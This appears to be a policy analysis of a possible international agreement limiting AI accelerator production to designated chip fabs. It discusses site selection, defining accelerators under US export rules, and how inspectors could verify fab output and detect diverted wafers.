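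Pairing each fab with a named packager would add a check. Inspectors could compare the accelerator wafers that leave the fab with those that arrive at the packager, and most cheating would require two unlisted plants to work together. Tainan is convenient for this because it has both kinds of plant. In Phoenix, TSMC's packaging plant is still only planned, so wafers from its fab there would have to go to another company or another country.

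Even a list of one building would allow a lot of production. If TSMC divides its 3 nm capacity evenly among four buildings, each can process about 480,000 wafers a year. Under the same assumptions as before (sixty large dies per wafer, 60% of them working, and two to four dies per accelerator), one building could supply roughly 4 to 9 million accelerators a year, provided there was enough HBM and packaging. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. A single building could replace all of them in two to five years, which is about as long as they last. Listing only that building would therefore cancel most of the growth planned for 2027 but let the world keep roughly the number of accelerators it has.

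### What has been proposed

No published proposal appears to name the fabs that would be allowed to make accelerators. *How to Catch a GPU* surveys eight proposed agreements, of which two would cap chip production, three would inspect fabs and six would track production, but it has no category for a list of permitted sites. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes the reverse option of shutting down specific fabs and confirming this by satellite images and electricity monitoring. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give countries production quotas to divide among their own manufacturers, which would set how much each country makes but not where.

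Article VI of MIRI's draft agreement is the closest text to a designated-fab rule. An international technical body would monitor each plant that makes or could make AI chips, and track every new chip until it reached a declared data center. If monitoring at a plant was not feasible or not yet in place, AI chip production there would stop until the body declared that monitoring was feasible and in place. The agreement's Executive Council, which would start with the United States and China as members, could also limit total annual production so that no country built up enough spare capacity to race ahead in AI after leaving the agreement.

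In effect, the technical body would keep a list open to any fab that accepted monitoring. To turn Article VI into a site rule, the parties would add an annex of named sites that could change only with their consent. The draft already has a similar rule for equipment. Selling AI chip-making machines, even between parties, would need consensus in the Council, so either of its first two members could block a new fab that depended on imported tools.

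One paragraph of the draft ends inspectors' duty to monitor a plant once it has been satisfactorily closed or converted to other work. That paragraph would have to be removed. A production line barred from making AI chips would be a converted plant that kept its tools, much as Fordow kept 1,044 centrifuges, so the agreement would depend on inspectors continuing to visit.

MIRI's researchers prefer to let AI chip production continue because of the benefits of using the chips. They keep a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback, in case monitoring or preventing smuggling proves infeasible. A total ban would bar every leading-edge line in the world from making AI chips.

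### Rules that already name fabs

The United States has already used lists of named fabs to control the supply of equipment. Its "validated end-user" status let approved companies receive controlled American tools at specified plants without a licence for each shipment. In October 2023 the US expanded this status for Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi, after new export controls could have cut off their supply of tools. TSMC's Nanjing fab later received the same status.

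In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the status from the Korean-owned plants at the end of the year, and TSMC soon learned that its Nanjing plant would lose it too. The department said it would license what the plants needed to keep running but not to expand or upgrade. All three companies then received annual licences for 2026. This is encouraging for the administration of a designated list, because it shows that a government can write rules for individual fabs and enforce them through the supply of tools and spare parts. The legal precedent is discouraging, because the firms had invested in reliance on a status with no end date, and one government ended it with four months' notice.

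The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 works through subsidies. A company that accepts money under it to build fabs in the United States may not materially expand advanced chip production in China for ten years, and may have to repay the whole award if it does. The Commerce Department's rule of 2023 defines a material expansion as one of more than 5%, and links it to new clean rooms or other physical space. Like vessel size under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a new clean room is easy to inspect, whereas extra output from an existing room is easy to miss. (It also means that a firm can raise output by improving its tools, as TSMC does constantly.)

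Both sets of rules restrict where foreign firms can expand, but not which products a fab may make. They depend on American leverage over companies that need American tools or want American money, and neither could bar SMIC from making accelerators.

### Earthquake, blockade and attack

If Tainan were the only designated site, anything that stopped work there would stop the legal production of accelerators everywhere. Earthquakes are the most likely cause and probably the least serious. One near Tainan in January 2025 ruined wafers in progress and cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion after insurance, less than 1% of its revenue that quarter. TSMC spreads the risk by starting its 2 nm process at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung at the same time, so that an earthquake, a power failure or contamination at one does not stop the other. A one-site list would forbid this precaution for accelerators. Pairing Fab 18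 with AP8 would increase the risk slightly, because both are in the same city.

A blockade would last longer. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel, and its electricity supply is already under strain, as TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) describes. The fabs also need imported chemicals and gases. In a war, the fabs might be damaged beyond repair, or the foreign suppliers who maintain their machines might leave. A country falling behind in AI might also bomb a lone designated fab, as Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and Fordow, if it thought this was the quickest way to hold back everyone else.

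The world already faces most of this danger because Fab 18 makes most accelerators, even without a treaty. A site rule would add to it by banning the obvious remedies, such as moving production to other lines or building capacity elsewhere in advance. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona, now $265 billion, is partly such a remedy, and a Tainan-only list would make much of it useless for accelerators.

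The immediate effect on AI would also be smaller than the effect on phones and cars, because accelerators already in data centers would keep working. If they last five years and production has been steady, a year without new ones would reduce the number in service by about a fifth. Supporters of a slowdown might not mind that. MIRI's researchers say one advantage of gathering chips into a few declared data centers is that other states could disable them if a party broke the agreement. The same reasoning applies to fabs, though it is an uncomfortable argument to make to the country hosting the fab.

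### Market power

TSMC can already choose its customers. It had 70.4% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce (2026). TechNode reports that the company planned to raise 3 nm prices by up to 15% in the second half of 2026. SemiAnalysis calls TSMC a "kingmaker" among the firms competing for 3 nm wafers. TSMC's gross margin in the third quarter was 66.4%.

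A designated list would protect that position by treaty. Today a customer who dislikes TSMC's prices can help Samsung or Intel catch up, as Tesla is doing. If the treaty barred their lines from making accelerators, Samsung and Intel would have little reason to improve their processes for those chips. If it also capped production, the price would rise until demand fell to the cap, and the listed firm could keep much of the increase. For example, if the cap were one million accelerators a year and buyers were willing to pay $10,000 more for each than they do now, they would pay an extra $10 billion a year without getting a better product.

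Governments could use ordinary remedies for this. They could auction the right to have accelerators made, so that the public received the extra money, or require listed fabs to serve all approved customers on equal terms. These remedies would work best if one government had authority over the firm. TSMC's fabs are mostly in Taiwan and its largest customers are American, so it isn't clear which government would regulate it or receive the auction money.

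### Who gets the fab?

Rivalry over location may be the hardest of these problems. Governments are already spending heavily to bring fabs home, and one that had paid for a fab would not readily agree to see it barred. Manufacturing Dive cites a January 2026 report that TSMC would expand in the United States as part of a $250 billion trade deal with Taiwan. The company has since announced another $100 billion for Arizona and said in October that it was considering Texas. It also switched its planned second fab in Japan from a 7 nm-class process to 3 nm, partly to meet local demand.

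China would object most, because a list with only TSMC's sites would make it dependent on Taiwan, which it claims as its own territory, and on American permission to buy. Tang and Tran describe how Beijing limits imports of foreign AI chips even when Washington allows them, in some cases by requiring firms to buy Chinese chips as well. Since Beijing turns down H200s to build up its own industry, it is very unlikely to close that industry in exchange for a promise of supply.

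The most promising answer is to give each major party one site. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 took a similar approach to missile defences, at first allowing the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each and later only one. The rule was the same for both sides, and each could choose what to protect.

For accelerators, the list might be Tainan, Phoenix, one Samsung site in South Korea and one SMIC site in Shanghai. That would allow four of about a dozen sites and bar the rest. No single earthquake or blockade could stop all production, and buyers would have two or three suppliers. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, but the IAEA already inspects nuclear material in Taiwan under special arrangements, a precedent for inspecting its fabs without settling its political status.

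Allowing each country one site would not make their production equal. Fab 18 can make many times more accelerators than SMIC can, and better ones. Phoenix could grow very large, since TSMC plans to keep adding fabs there and all of them would count as one site. The missile treaty dealt with this by also limiting each site to 100 interceptors, and a chip agreement would likewise need a production cap for each site. Setting those caps would probably take longer than choosing the sites, because China would want room to catch up and the United States would have little reason to allow it.

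The other common-sense answer is a reserve site. The parties could name a line, otherwise barred from making accelerators, that could start making them if a designated fab was out of action for, say, three months. It would have to be an existing line. TSMC told investors in July that a new process now takes five to seven years to develop, equip and bring to high volume. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly says that lifting a quota may bring no extra chips for several years if fabs are already full.

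But a reserve fab kept ready for emergencies could also be started quickly in a breach, as the cascades that Iran kept spinning at Fordow were. A stockpile of finished accelerators would avoid this, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a related scheme in which a public reserve would buy chips and release them gradually. Whoever held the stockpile, though, could break the agreement without using a fab, so it would have to be small, jointly controlled and preferably kept outside the countries most likely to want it.

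## How would the rule tell accelerators from other chips made on the same lines?

The rule at Fordow banned a material, so any new uranium there was a breach. Inspectors at a line barred from making accelerators would have no forbidden material to look for, because its wafers would differ from a designated fab's only in their circuits. The agreement would therefore need to define an accelerator, preferably in terms that inspectors can apply before the wafer is cut into chips.

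The US government already has a definition of AI accelerators because it restricts their export to China and some other countries. Its rules concern who may receive a chip, whereas a site rule concerns where a company may make it, so only some of the US tests would work for a site rule.

### What inspectors could measure

The most direct test is computing speed. Running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each result to a running total. The American measure, total processing performance (TPP), counts these multiply-accumulate steps and gives more weight to steps on longer numbers:

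TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export controls, gives the full definition in its rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The 2 in the formula is easy to count twice, because manufacturers already count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations when they quote a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Doubling the quoted speed again would wrongly give about 31,600.

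Manufacturers also often quote a speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. This typically doubles the figure too, so the rule uses the speed without skipping. A newer American rule's limit of 12 million TPP gives a rough check on the H100 result. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats an estimate that this limit equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each.

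Current accelerators score much higher. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 36,000. For Rubin, Nvidia has announced 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second in training, which gives 140,000. If a chip gets different scores at different bit lengths, the highest one counts under the rule.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The rule counts only dies with non-planar transistors, which include all those made on a leading-edge line. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. This test helps catch small chips that each have a modest TPP but would be powerful if combined.

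TPP and performance density both depend on a speed that nobody can see on a wafer. Die area is much easier to check, and inspectors can use it to estimate the number of transistors. Under the American rule, the manufacturer multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre. Real designs are less tightly packed, so the estimate is usually too high. If a process can fit 140 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as having 35 billion, even if the design has only 25 billion. In close cases, the manufacturer may instead use standard software to count the transistors in the layout file.

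Another sign is HBM, the stacked memory used in most accelerators but not in phone or laptop chips. A die that connects directly to HBM needs a wide band of special circuits along its edge, which someone examining the layout could recognise. Finally, the agreement could require the designer to declare what the chip is for. This declaration would be easy to collect but also to falsify, so it would be worth little without other evidence.

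### How the American export rules draw the line

The United States classifies advanced AI chips under entry 3A090 of its export control list. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), the main category, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density is at least 5.92. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

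Export control entry 3A090.a exempts a chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers, as long as its total processing performance is below 4,800. At 4,800 or more, the chip's purpose no longer exempts it, though the exporter may qualify for a lighter procedure.

These thresholds were little help to foundries, the companies that make chips to other firms' designs. A designer could understate a chip's performance, and the foundry had no good way to check. Contracts could prevent it from analysing the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. The official warning sign was a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that smaller chips could also exceed the performance thresholds. The bureau also described how a customer could order dies just under the limit and have a packaging company combine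 them into something well over it.

The foundry rule of January 2025 therefore reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packager exports a logic chip made on a 16/14 nm process or better, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for a data center. As first written, the rule allowed three ways to overcome that presumption:

- The designer is "approved", meaning that the US government has vetted it, or "authorized", meaning that it is based in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries and lets the foundry report on it.
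- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished unit has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on an approved list makes the same attestation.

The limit applies to the total number of transistors across all the dies in the package. For chips without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The wording leaves out 2028, presumably by mistake. Staying under the limit only removes the presumption, and a chip with a TPP of 5,000 still falls under 3A090.a however few transistors it has.

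The original lists named 33 designers and 24 packagers. The designers include Nvidia and AMD, but also Apple, Qualcomm and Boeing. Trusting all of them makes sense for export control, where the worry is that a Chinese company might order accelerators under another firm's name. The list would not work for a site rule, because a production line barred from making accelerators could work for Apple but would have to turn away most of Nvidia's orders. An agreement could copy the presumption and the transistor count, but it would have to drop the exemption for trusted designers and test each design.

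The reporting duties would be more useful to copy. Foundries have to report every quarter on the 3A090.a chips they make for authorized designers, listing each chip's designer, product name and quantity sold. If they reported every chip made on a leading-edge line this way, inspectors would have declarations to check.

### What is in force in late 2026

The presumption still applies, but officials have changed the ways to overcome it twice this year. In April the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved designers' deadline for seeking approved status to 31 December 2026. Firms that apply can count as authorized for 180 days after that date.

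The larger change, made by the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It gives designers in countries that need a licence for advanced AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the narrower routes apply to designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The law firm's list of main changes includes no new performance thresholds for 3A090.a.

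이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that the current US rule sharply cuts back the route through approved packagers to stop Chinese firms from using shell companies in third countries to obtain advanced chips. The report also describes worries about the effect on Samsung's foundry business and on Korean packagers. With this change, the US government relies less on transistor counts and more on knowing who the designer is, which makes the current rule a slightly worse model for a site rule than the original was.

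The new rule also shows how a false alarm can harm chip designers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers of advanced chips in Israel cannot become authorized because of where they are based. Those without approved status face immediate disruption, since foundries now need a licence to send them certain chips from anywhere in the world. In January 2025 the bureau expected the original foundry rule to produce only 375 extra licence applications a year. Even if the true number is several times higher, it would still be small for an industry of this size. Most of the burden probably falls on a few designers whose location makes them ineligible for authorization.

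### Five hard cases

The tests agree about an H100 and about an ordinary phone processor but disagree about the products in between, as the real chips below show. The TPP figures come from the manufacturers' published speeds, and the laptop chip's figure is a rough estimate.

| Chip | TPP | Transistors | Test that catches it | Cost of a false alarm from that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laptop processor (Apple M3 Max) | Probably under 1,000 | 92 billion | Transistor count, wrongly | Laptop makers lose access to most leading-edge lines |
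| Gaming GPU (Nvidia RTX 5090) | 6,700 | 92 billion | TPP | Gaming cards compete with accelerators for designated fabs |
| Network switch chip (Nvidia Spectrum-4) | Close to zero | 100 billion | Transistor count, wrongly | Shortages of equipment for all kinds of networks |
| Accelerator split into small dies (AMD MI300X) | 20,900 in total, 2,600 per compute die | 153 billion in total | Performance density of each die | Small AI processors for cars and robots have to move |
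| Accelerator without HBM (Groq's first chip) | 6,000 | About 27 billion | TPP | High-end gaming and workstation chips have to move |

A transistor limit cannot be the definition, because the laptop processor and the switch chip are about as large as an accelerator but do little of its arithmetic. Apple's M4, used in its cheaper laptops, has 28 billion transistors, so a slightly larger successor would exceed the American rule's limit of 30 billion. This is workable under the American rule because Apple is an approved designer. Under a site rule with the same limit but no approved designers, Apple would have to prove that each new laptop chip is not an accelerator.

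Checking for HBM alone would not settle these cases either. Broadcom's Jericho chips, which direct traffic in large networks, use HBM to store data waiting to be sent, and Intel has sold a server processor with HBM. An HBM test would wrongly cover both, though such products are few and the companies could probably get exemptions quickly.

Gaming GPUs are the hardest case because flagging them would be partly justified. The RTX 5090 has no high-bandwidth memory and Nvidia sells it for gaming, but its total processing performance (TPP) is about 42% of an H100's. If a barred line made a million of them a year, their combined TPP would equal that of roughly 420,000 H100s. They would make a worse AI cluster than those H100s, since each card has less memory and much slower links to other cards. Even so, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*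 would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and by TPP that is only about 38 RTX 5090s.

Nvidia's RTX 5080, a smaller gaming GPU, has a TPP of about 3,600 on a die of 378 square millimetres, a density of about 9.5. It would be a 3A090.a chip if Nvidia marketed it for data centers. A site rule that kept the exemption for purpose would let barred lines make a chip with nearly a quarter of an H100's TPP because of how Nvidia advertises it.

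A false alarm matters less under a site rule than under an export ban, because the designer can still have the chip made at a designated fab. Nvidia's gaming GPUs might be barely affected, since they use the same family of TSMC processes as Blackwell accelerators and may already come from Tainan. A false alarm does more harm if the designated fabs are full, or if the designer uses another foundry and has to rework its layout for a new process. The agreement would also have to exclude gaming GPUs from any cap on accelerators, or set the cap high enough to include them.

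A low threshold for AI arithmetic therefore seems sensible, as does having the rule cover high-end gaming GPUs. But a low threshold for transistor count would be a mistake, because it would restrict laptop and network chips, which sell in large numbers, without limiting AI.

Accelerators split across several dies are already ordinary products. AMD's MI300X has eight small compute dies, each about 115 square millimetres, on top of four larger ones that handle connections. Each compute die would probably pass the 30-billion-transistor test on its own. The HBM connections are on the larger dies, which are made on an older process, so an inspector would find none on a compute wafer. But each compute die has a TPP of about 2,600 and a performance density of about 23, nearly four times the 5.92 threshold.

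AMD could try to get each die under the 1,600 floor by dividing the same computing power among at least 14 dies. An agreement could address this by lowering the floor, or by applying only the density test to dies designed to connect to others like them. A designer could then reduce the density by adding other circuits or leaving blank space, but reaching 5.92 would take nearly four times as much silicon. A fab with limited capacity could hardly hide that, and the chips would be very expensive.

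Performance density can also flag chips that aren't accelerators. Nvidia's Thor, a processor for cars and robots, scores about 4,000, and much of its die does the same arithmetic as an accelerator. A carmaker's supply could then depend on whether negotiators regarded a self-driving system as AI, which would be awkward. Negotiators could exempt such chips by name, but only after checking that nobody could use them in a data center.

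Groq designed its first chip to run AI models quickly and kept the working data in memory on the die, so the chip needed no HBM. With about 27 billion transistors, it would stay under the American transistor limit, although its TPP is above 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered a chip under that limit very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip, but this one is an exception. The chip is old and was made on a 14 nm process, which a 7 nm cutoff would not cover, but a designer could build something similar on a newer process.

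### Designing around a threshold

MIRI's web notes, *If Anyone Builds It*, call AI chips "easily differentiated" from other chips made by the same processes, while its *International Agreement* paper says there is no bright line between the two. Both statements can be true. The web notes describe the chips as a "snapshot", identifiable for now by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, and add that designs would change over time. Designers have so far had little reason to make an accelerator look like something else, but a site rule would give them one.

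A tariff that the United States introduced in January 2026 shows that numerical criteria can precisely identify existing products. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), it covers chips with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, or a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and a bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), from the American think tank IAPS, concludes that these criteria appear to cover only Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but is not covered because its memory is slower. Such ranges work for a tariff on two known products, but a new chip with slightly faster memory could fall outside them.

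Export controls show how chip designers respond to a technical limit when they have a strong reason to avoid it. The first American limits, in October 2022, applied to chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which kept most of the H100's speed but had slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security had found that some chips outside the limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones, so it based the limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density instead.

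Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. A second category of the new controls, 3A090.b, covered somewhat weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The controls had some effect, since the H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP. But the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic when a model is generating text. A site rule based on TPP alone would similarly push designers towards chips that are poor for training and good for running models.

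The H20 is even harder for inspectors at a fab to deal with, because it uses the same die as the H100 with many of the processing units switched off. The wafers are therefore identical, and the operator of a barred line could claim to be making H20s while making H100s. A site rule should count every processing unit on the die, whether or not the finished product uses it. Export rules need not do this, because officials can examine the finished product. For example, the China licensing policy of January 2026 requires an independent laboratory in the United States to check a chip's performance before export, according to Mayer Brown.

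Ordinary chips would also eventually cross a fixed threshold as they improve. Nvidia's GB10, a processor for small desktop computers, already has a TPP of about 2,000. If a large laptop processor now scores 800 and that score doubles every two and a half years, laptop chips would pass 4,800 in about six and a half years, less than halfway through a 15-year agreement. They would then have to be made in the designated fabs. The parties could raise the threshold on a fixed schedule, as the American rule does with transistors, but barred lines could then make chips that count as accelerators now. A group of those chips would be just as capable in ten years as it is today.

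### Could the test move to packaging?

Several of these problems would be smaller if inspectors tested the finished unit. At the packaging plant, they could see how many dies go into it and whether it has HBM. A design split into fourteen dies would again look like one accelerator. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned similarly when it accepted attestations from foundries that do their own packaging. Such a foundry knows whether the finished unit exceeds the transistor limit without relying on its customer's word.

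The drawback is that a barred line would have made the dies before packaging. A country could stockpile them, much like partly enriched uranium, and break the agreement by packaging them all at once. The test would also miss chips that need no advanced packaging, such as Groq's designs and gaming GPUs used for AI.

Packaging works better as a second check. The parties could extend the pairing of fabs with named packagers to cover barred lines. Those packagers would not be allowed to attach HBM to the dies and could combine the dies only as the designer had declared.

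The parties could also manage without a perfect definition of an accelerator by adopting the idea of authorised designs from *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* and approving chips one at a time. Each barred line would start with a register of the chips it already makes, which would serve as a baseline much as the record of old uranium did at Fordow. Making any other chip on the line would be a breach until reviewers had approved it. Reviewers could use thresholds for TPP, density and HBM to presume whether a chip is an accelerator, and look more closely at one that came just under all of them. A leading-edge design can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so there should be few enough new ones to review individually.

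Designers would dislike this review, because reviewers would see valuable secrets and could delay a rival's product. A phone company that launches a new model every September cannot wait six months for a decision. Reviewers would also need the chip's layout file and would still have to judge performance from it. Contracts may stop foundries from analysing such files, but a treaty could override those contracts and make the designer explain the chip to reviewers. Approval would determine which chips a barred line may make, and inspectors would have to confirm that the circuits on its wafers match the approved file.

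## How could inspectors check designated fabs and barred lines?

Once an agreement had listed the designated fabs and approved the chips that other lines may make, inspectors would have to count the accelerators made at those fabs, confirm that the barred lines made none, and search for covert fabs. The IAEA had similar tasks at Natanz, at Fordow and in the rest of Iran, respectively.

Wafers are easier to keep track of than uranium gas, so the checks at known fabs look manageable in theory. Finding a hidden fab depends mostly on knowing where the chip-making machines are. That is fairly easy while a few companies make them, but it will become harder if China learns to make its own.

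### What researchers think is feasible

Baker (2023) gives the most detailed scheme in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. An operator could cheat by understating the output of its declared machines, hiding extra machines inside a declared fab, or building a secret fab. Baker suggests catching understated output with instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on purchases of materials, and monitored gates. Inspectors would look for hidden machines by searching the building and comparing its rooms with the declared plans. Governments would look for secret fabs with satellites and spies, suppliers would open their sales records, and inspectors could demand to visit suspicious sites.

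Baker estimates that a combination of these methods, together with checks on chips in data centers, would have at least a 90% chance of catching a serious violation. Baker bases that estimate on an analogy with nuclear inspections, and the combination does not include the methods for finding secret fabs.

The nuclear record supports this difference in confidence. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under the IAEA's standard safeguards. But the same safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants. The record at declared plants is good partly because nobody tried to divert material, so it is better evidence that inspections deter cheating than that they would catch it.

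Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines, and could examine a sample of chips partway through production. The obvious way to evade these checks is to hide some of the manufacturing capacity.

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart rate many verification methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A "high" rating means they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means some innovation is needed but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. They assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their ratings.

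| Method | Main use | Published judgement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and staff interviews in fabs | Designated fabs and barred lines | High, under a year (Scher and Thiergart) | Exposes trade secrets |
| Monitored gates | Designated fabs and barred lines | High, under two years, but rated for data centers (Scher and Thiergart) | Dies are small and light |
| Instruments on machines | Designated fabs | Part of a combination with at least a 90% chance of detection (Baker) | Operators may object or tamper |
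| Limits inferred from floor area and machines | Designated fabs | Possible, with no rating (Wasil and colleagues) | Too coarse for small diversions |
| Tracking of tools and materials | Covert fabs | Medium, one to three years (Scher and Thiergart) | Many materials are not specific to AI chips |
| Satellites, informants and other intelligence | Covert fabs | High, under a year (Scher and Thiergart) | A fab may look like an ordinary factory |

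Harack, Trager and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions in *Verification for International AI Governance*, for example that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. They still conclude that five years of serious effort could make rules on data-center computing verifiable. None of the six example agreements they rate limits chip production, so their conclusion has little direct bearing on fabs. Fabs should be easier to verify in one respect, because inspectors would be counting objects and would not need to know what anyone had computed.

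Nobody appears to have published a trial of these methods in a working fab. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, from March 2026, still calls for research into how to implement the most promising methods, and *How to Catch a GPU*, from July, leaves implementation details to future work. In a simple but useful trial, one willing company could hide forty boxes of dummy wafers among its normal production for a month while inspectors tried to find them. Wasil and colleagues recommend similar adversarial exercises, but conducted on paper.

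### What could 1,000 missing wafers a month make?

Suppose a designated fab secretly diverts 1,000 accelerator wafers a month. A wafer is 300 millimetres across, and the H100's die has an area of 814 square millimetres. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

dies = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A),

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the dies that the edge cuts off. The result is about 63. If 65% of them work, each wafer gives about 41 good dies, or 20 accelerators with two dies each. The diverted wafers would make nearly 250,000 accelerators a year.

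The 65% yield is the least certain input. In the simplest model of manufacturing defects, the share of perfect dies is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a plausible figure for a mature leading-edge process, only 44% of such large dies would be perfect. But manufacturers also sell imperfect dies with the faulty parts switched off, so 65% is reasonable. The H100, for example, uses 132 of the 144 processing blocks on its die. At a 45% yield, the diversion would give about 170,000 accelerators a year, and at 85% about 320,000.

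If each accelerator matched Nvidia's B200, 250,000 of them would have the total processing performance of about 560,000 H100s. That many would be a serious violation under any of the proposed agreements, but only a small part of a large fab's output.

| Compared with | Approximate size | Share diverted |
|---|---|---|
| One 3 nm building at TSMC's Fab 18 | 40,000 wafers a month | 2.5% |
| All of TSMC's 3 nm capacity | 160,000–175,000 wafers a month | 0.6% |
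| Fab 18 as a whole | Perhaps 250,000 wafers a month | 0.4% |
| World production of accelerators | Perhaps 9 million a year | Just under 3% |

The last figure is a rough calculation. The count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips cited in *How to Catch a GPU* covers several years of production. If production grew by about 80% a year, like TSMC's shipments of accelerator wafers, about 45% of those chips came from the latest year.

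### How accurate must the count be?

Diverting 100,000 accelerators a year would take about 4,900 wafers, or 1% of the yearly output of one 3 nm building. For a statistical check to catch that loss 95% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, the loss must be about 3.3 times the standard error of the count, so the standard error would have to be below about 0.3% of output. If the agreement listed the whole of Fab 18, the same diversion would be 0.16% of output, and the error would have to be below 0.05%. For comparison, the IAEA's planning figure for the accuracy of accounts at enrichment plants is 0.2%.

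A count of wafers could be much more accurate than that, since wafers are separate objects with identity marks. In a modern fab, overhead rails carry them between machines in closed boxes that hold up to 25 each, and the fab's software tracks every box. Cameras and readers where the boxes enter and leave the rails would give inspectors an independent record of most movements. The main difficulty is that an operator could give false explanations for missing wafers. A building that scraps 2% of its 40,000 wafers a month would scrap 800, so its operator could hide much of the diversion by exaggerating the scrap. The fab should have to keep its scrapped wafers, including broken ones, until inspectors have counted or weighed them.

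Misreporting yield is a bigger loophole. If an operator understates the share of working dies by one percentage point at a building that makes only accelerators, it can hide about 300,000 good dies a year, enough for 150,000 accelerators. Inspectors could hardly estimate yield that precisely from outside, but they could account for every die, working or not. If 63 dies enter the cutting machine, 63 must come out, and the faulty ones must go into a sealed container for destruction. Inspectors would then retest a random sample of the dies labeled faulty, since an operator might label good ones as bad and retrieve them later.

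This gives a sequence of records that should agree:

1. Suppliers report how many blank wafers they delivered.
2. The fab's lithography machines record how many wafers they exposed and with which masks.
3. The fab reports the wafers it finished, scrapped or still has in production.
4. The packager reports the dies it received, used and destroyed.
5. Memory makers report how many HBM stacks they sent to the packager.
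6. The packager reports how many accelerators it finished and who received them.

A B200 uses eight HBM stacks, so 250,000 similar accelerators would need about 2 million stacks. The records of the three main HBM makers would show a large discrepancy unless one of them was also cheating. If the checks on dies, memory and packaging each had a 70% chance of catching the diversion, and their errors were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one caught it. Independence is doubtful where one government influences the fab, the memory maker and the packager. China could come closest to having that influence if CXMT succeeds with HBM.

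Estimating capacity from the number of machines, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, would not detect a diversion this small. Suppose each 3 nm wafer passes through an EUV lithography machine 20 times, and one machine handles 100 wafers an hour on average. A building that processes 40,000 wafers a month then needs about eleven EUV machines, and the 1,000 diverted wafers take up little more than a quarter of one machine's time. Inspectors could detect the diversion from the machines' logs.

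Smaller diversions of chips would also come to matter over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given AI capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a threshold of 100,000 accelerators would have to fall to about 11,000 after two years to give the same protection. MIRI's draft would restrict AI research partly for this reason. An agreement that limited fabs but not research would need increasingly precise chip counts.

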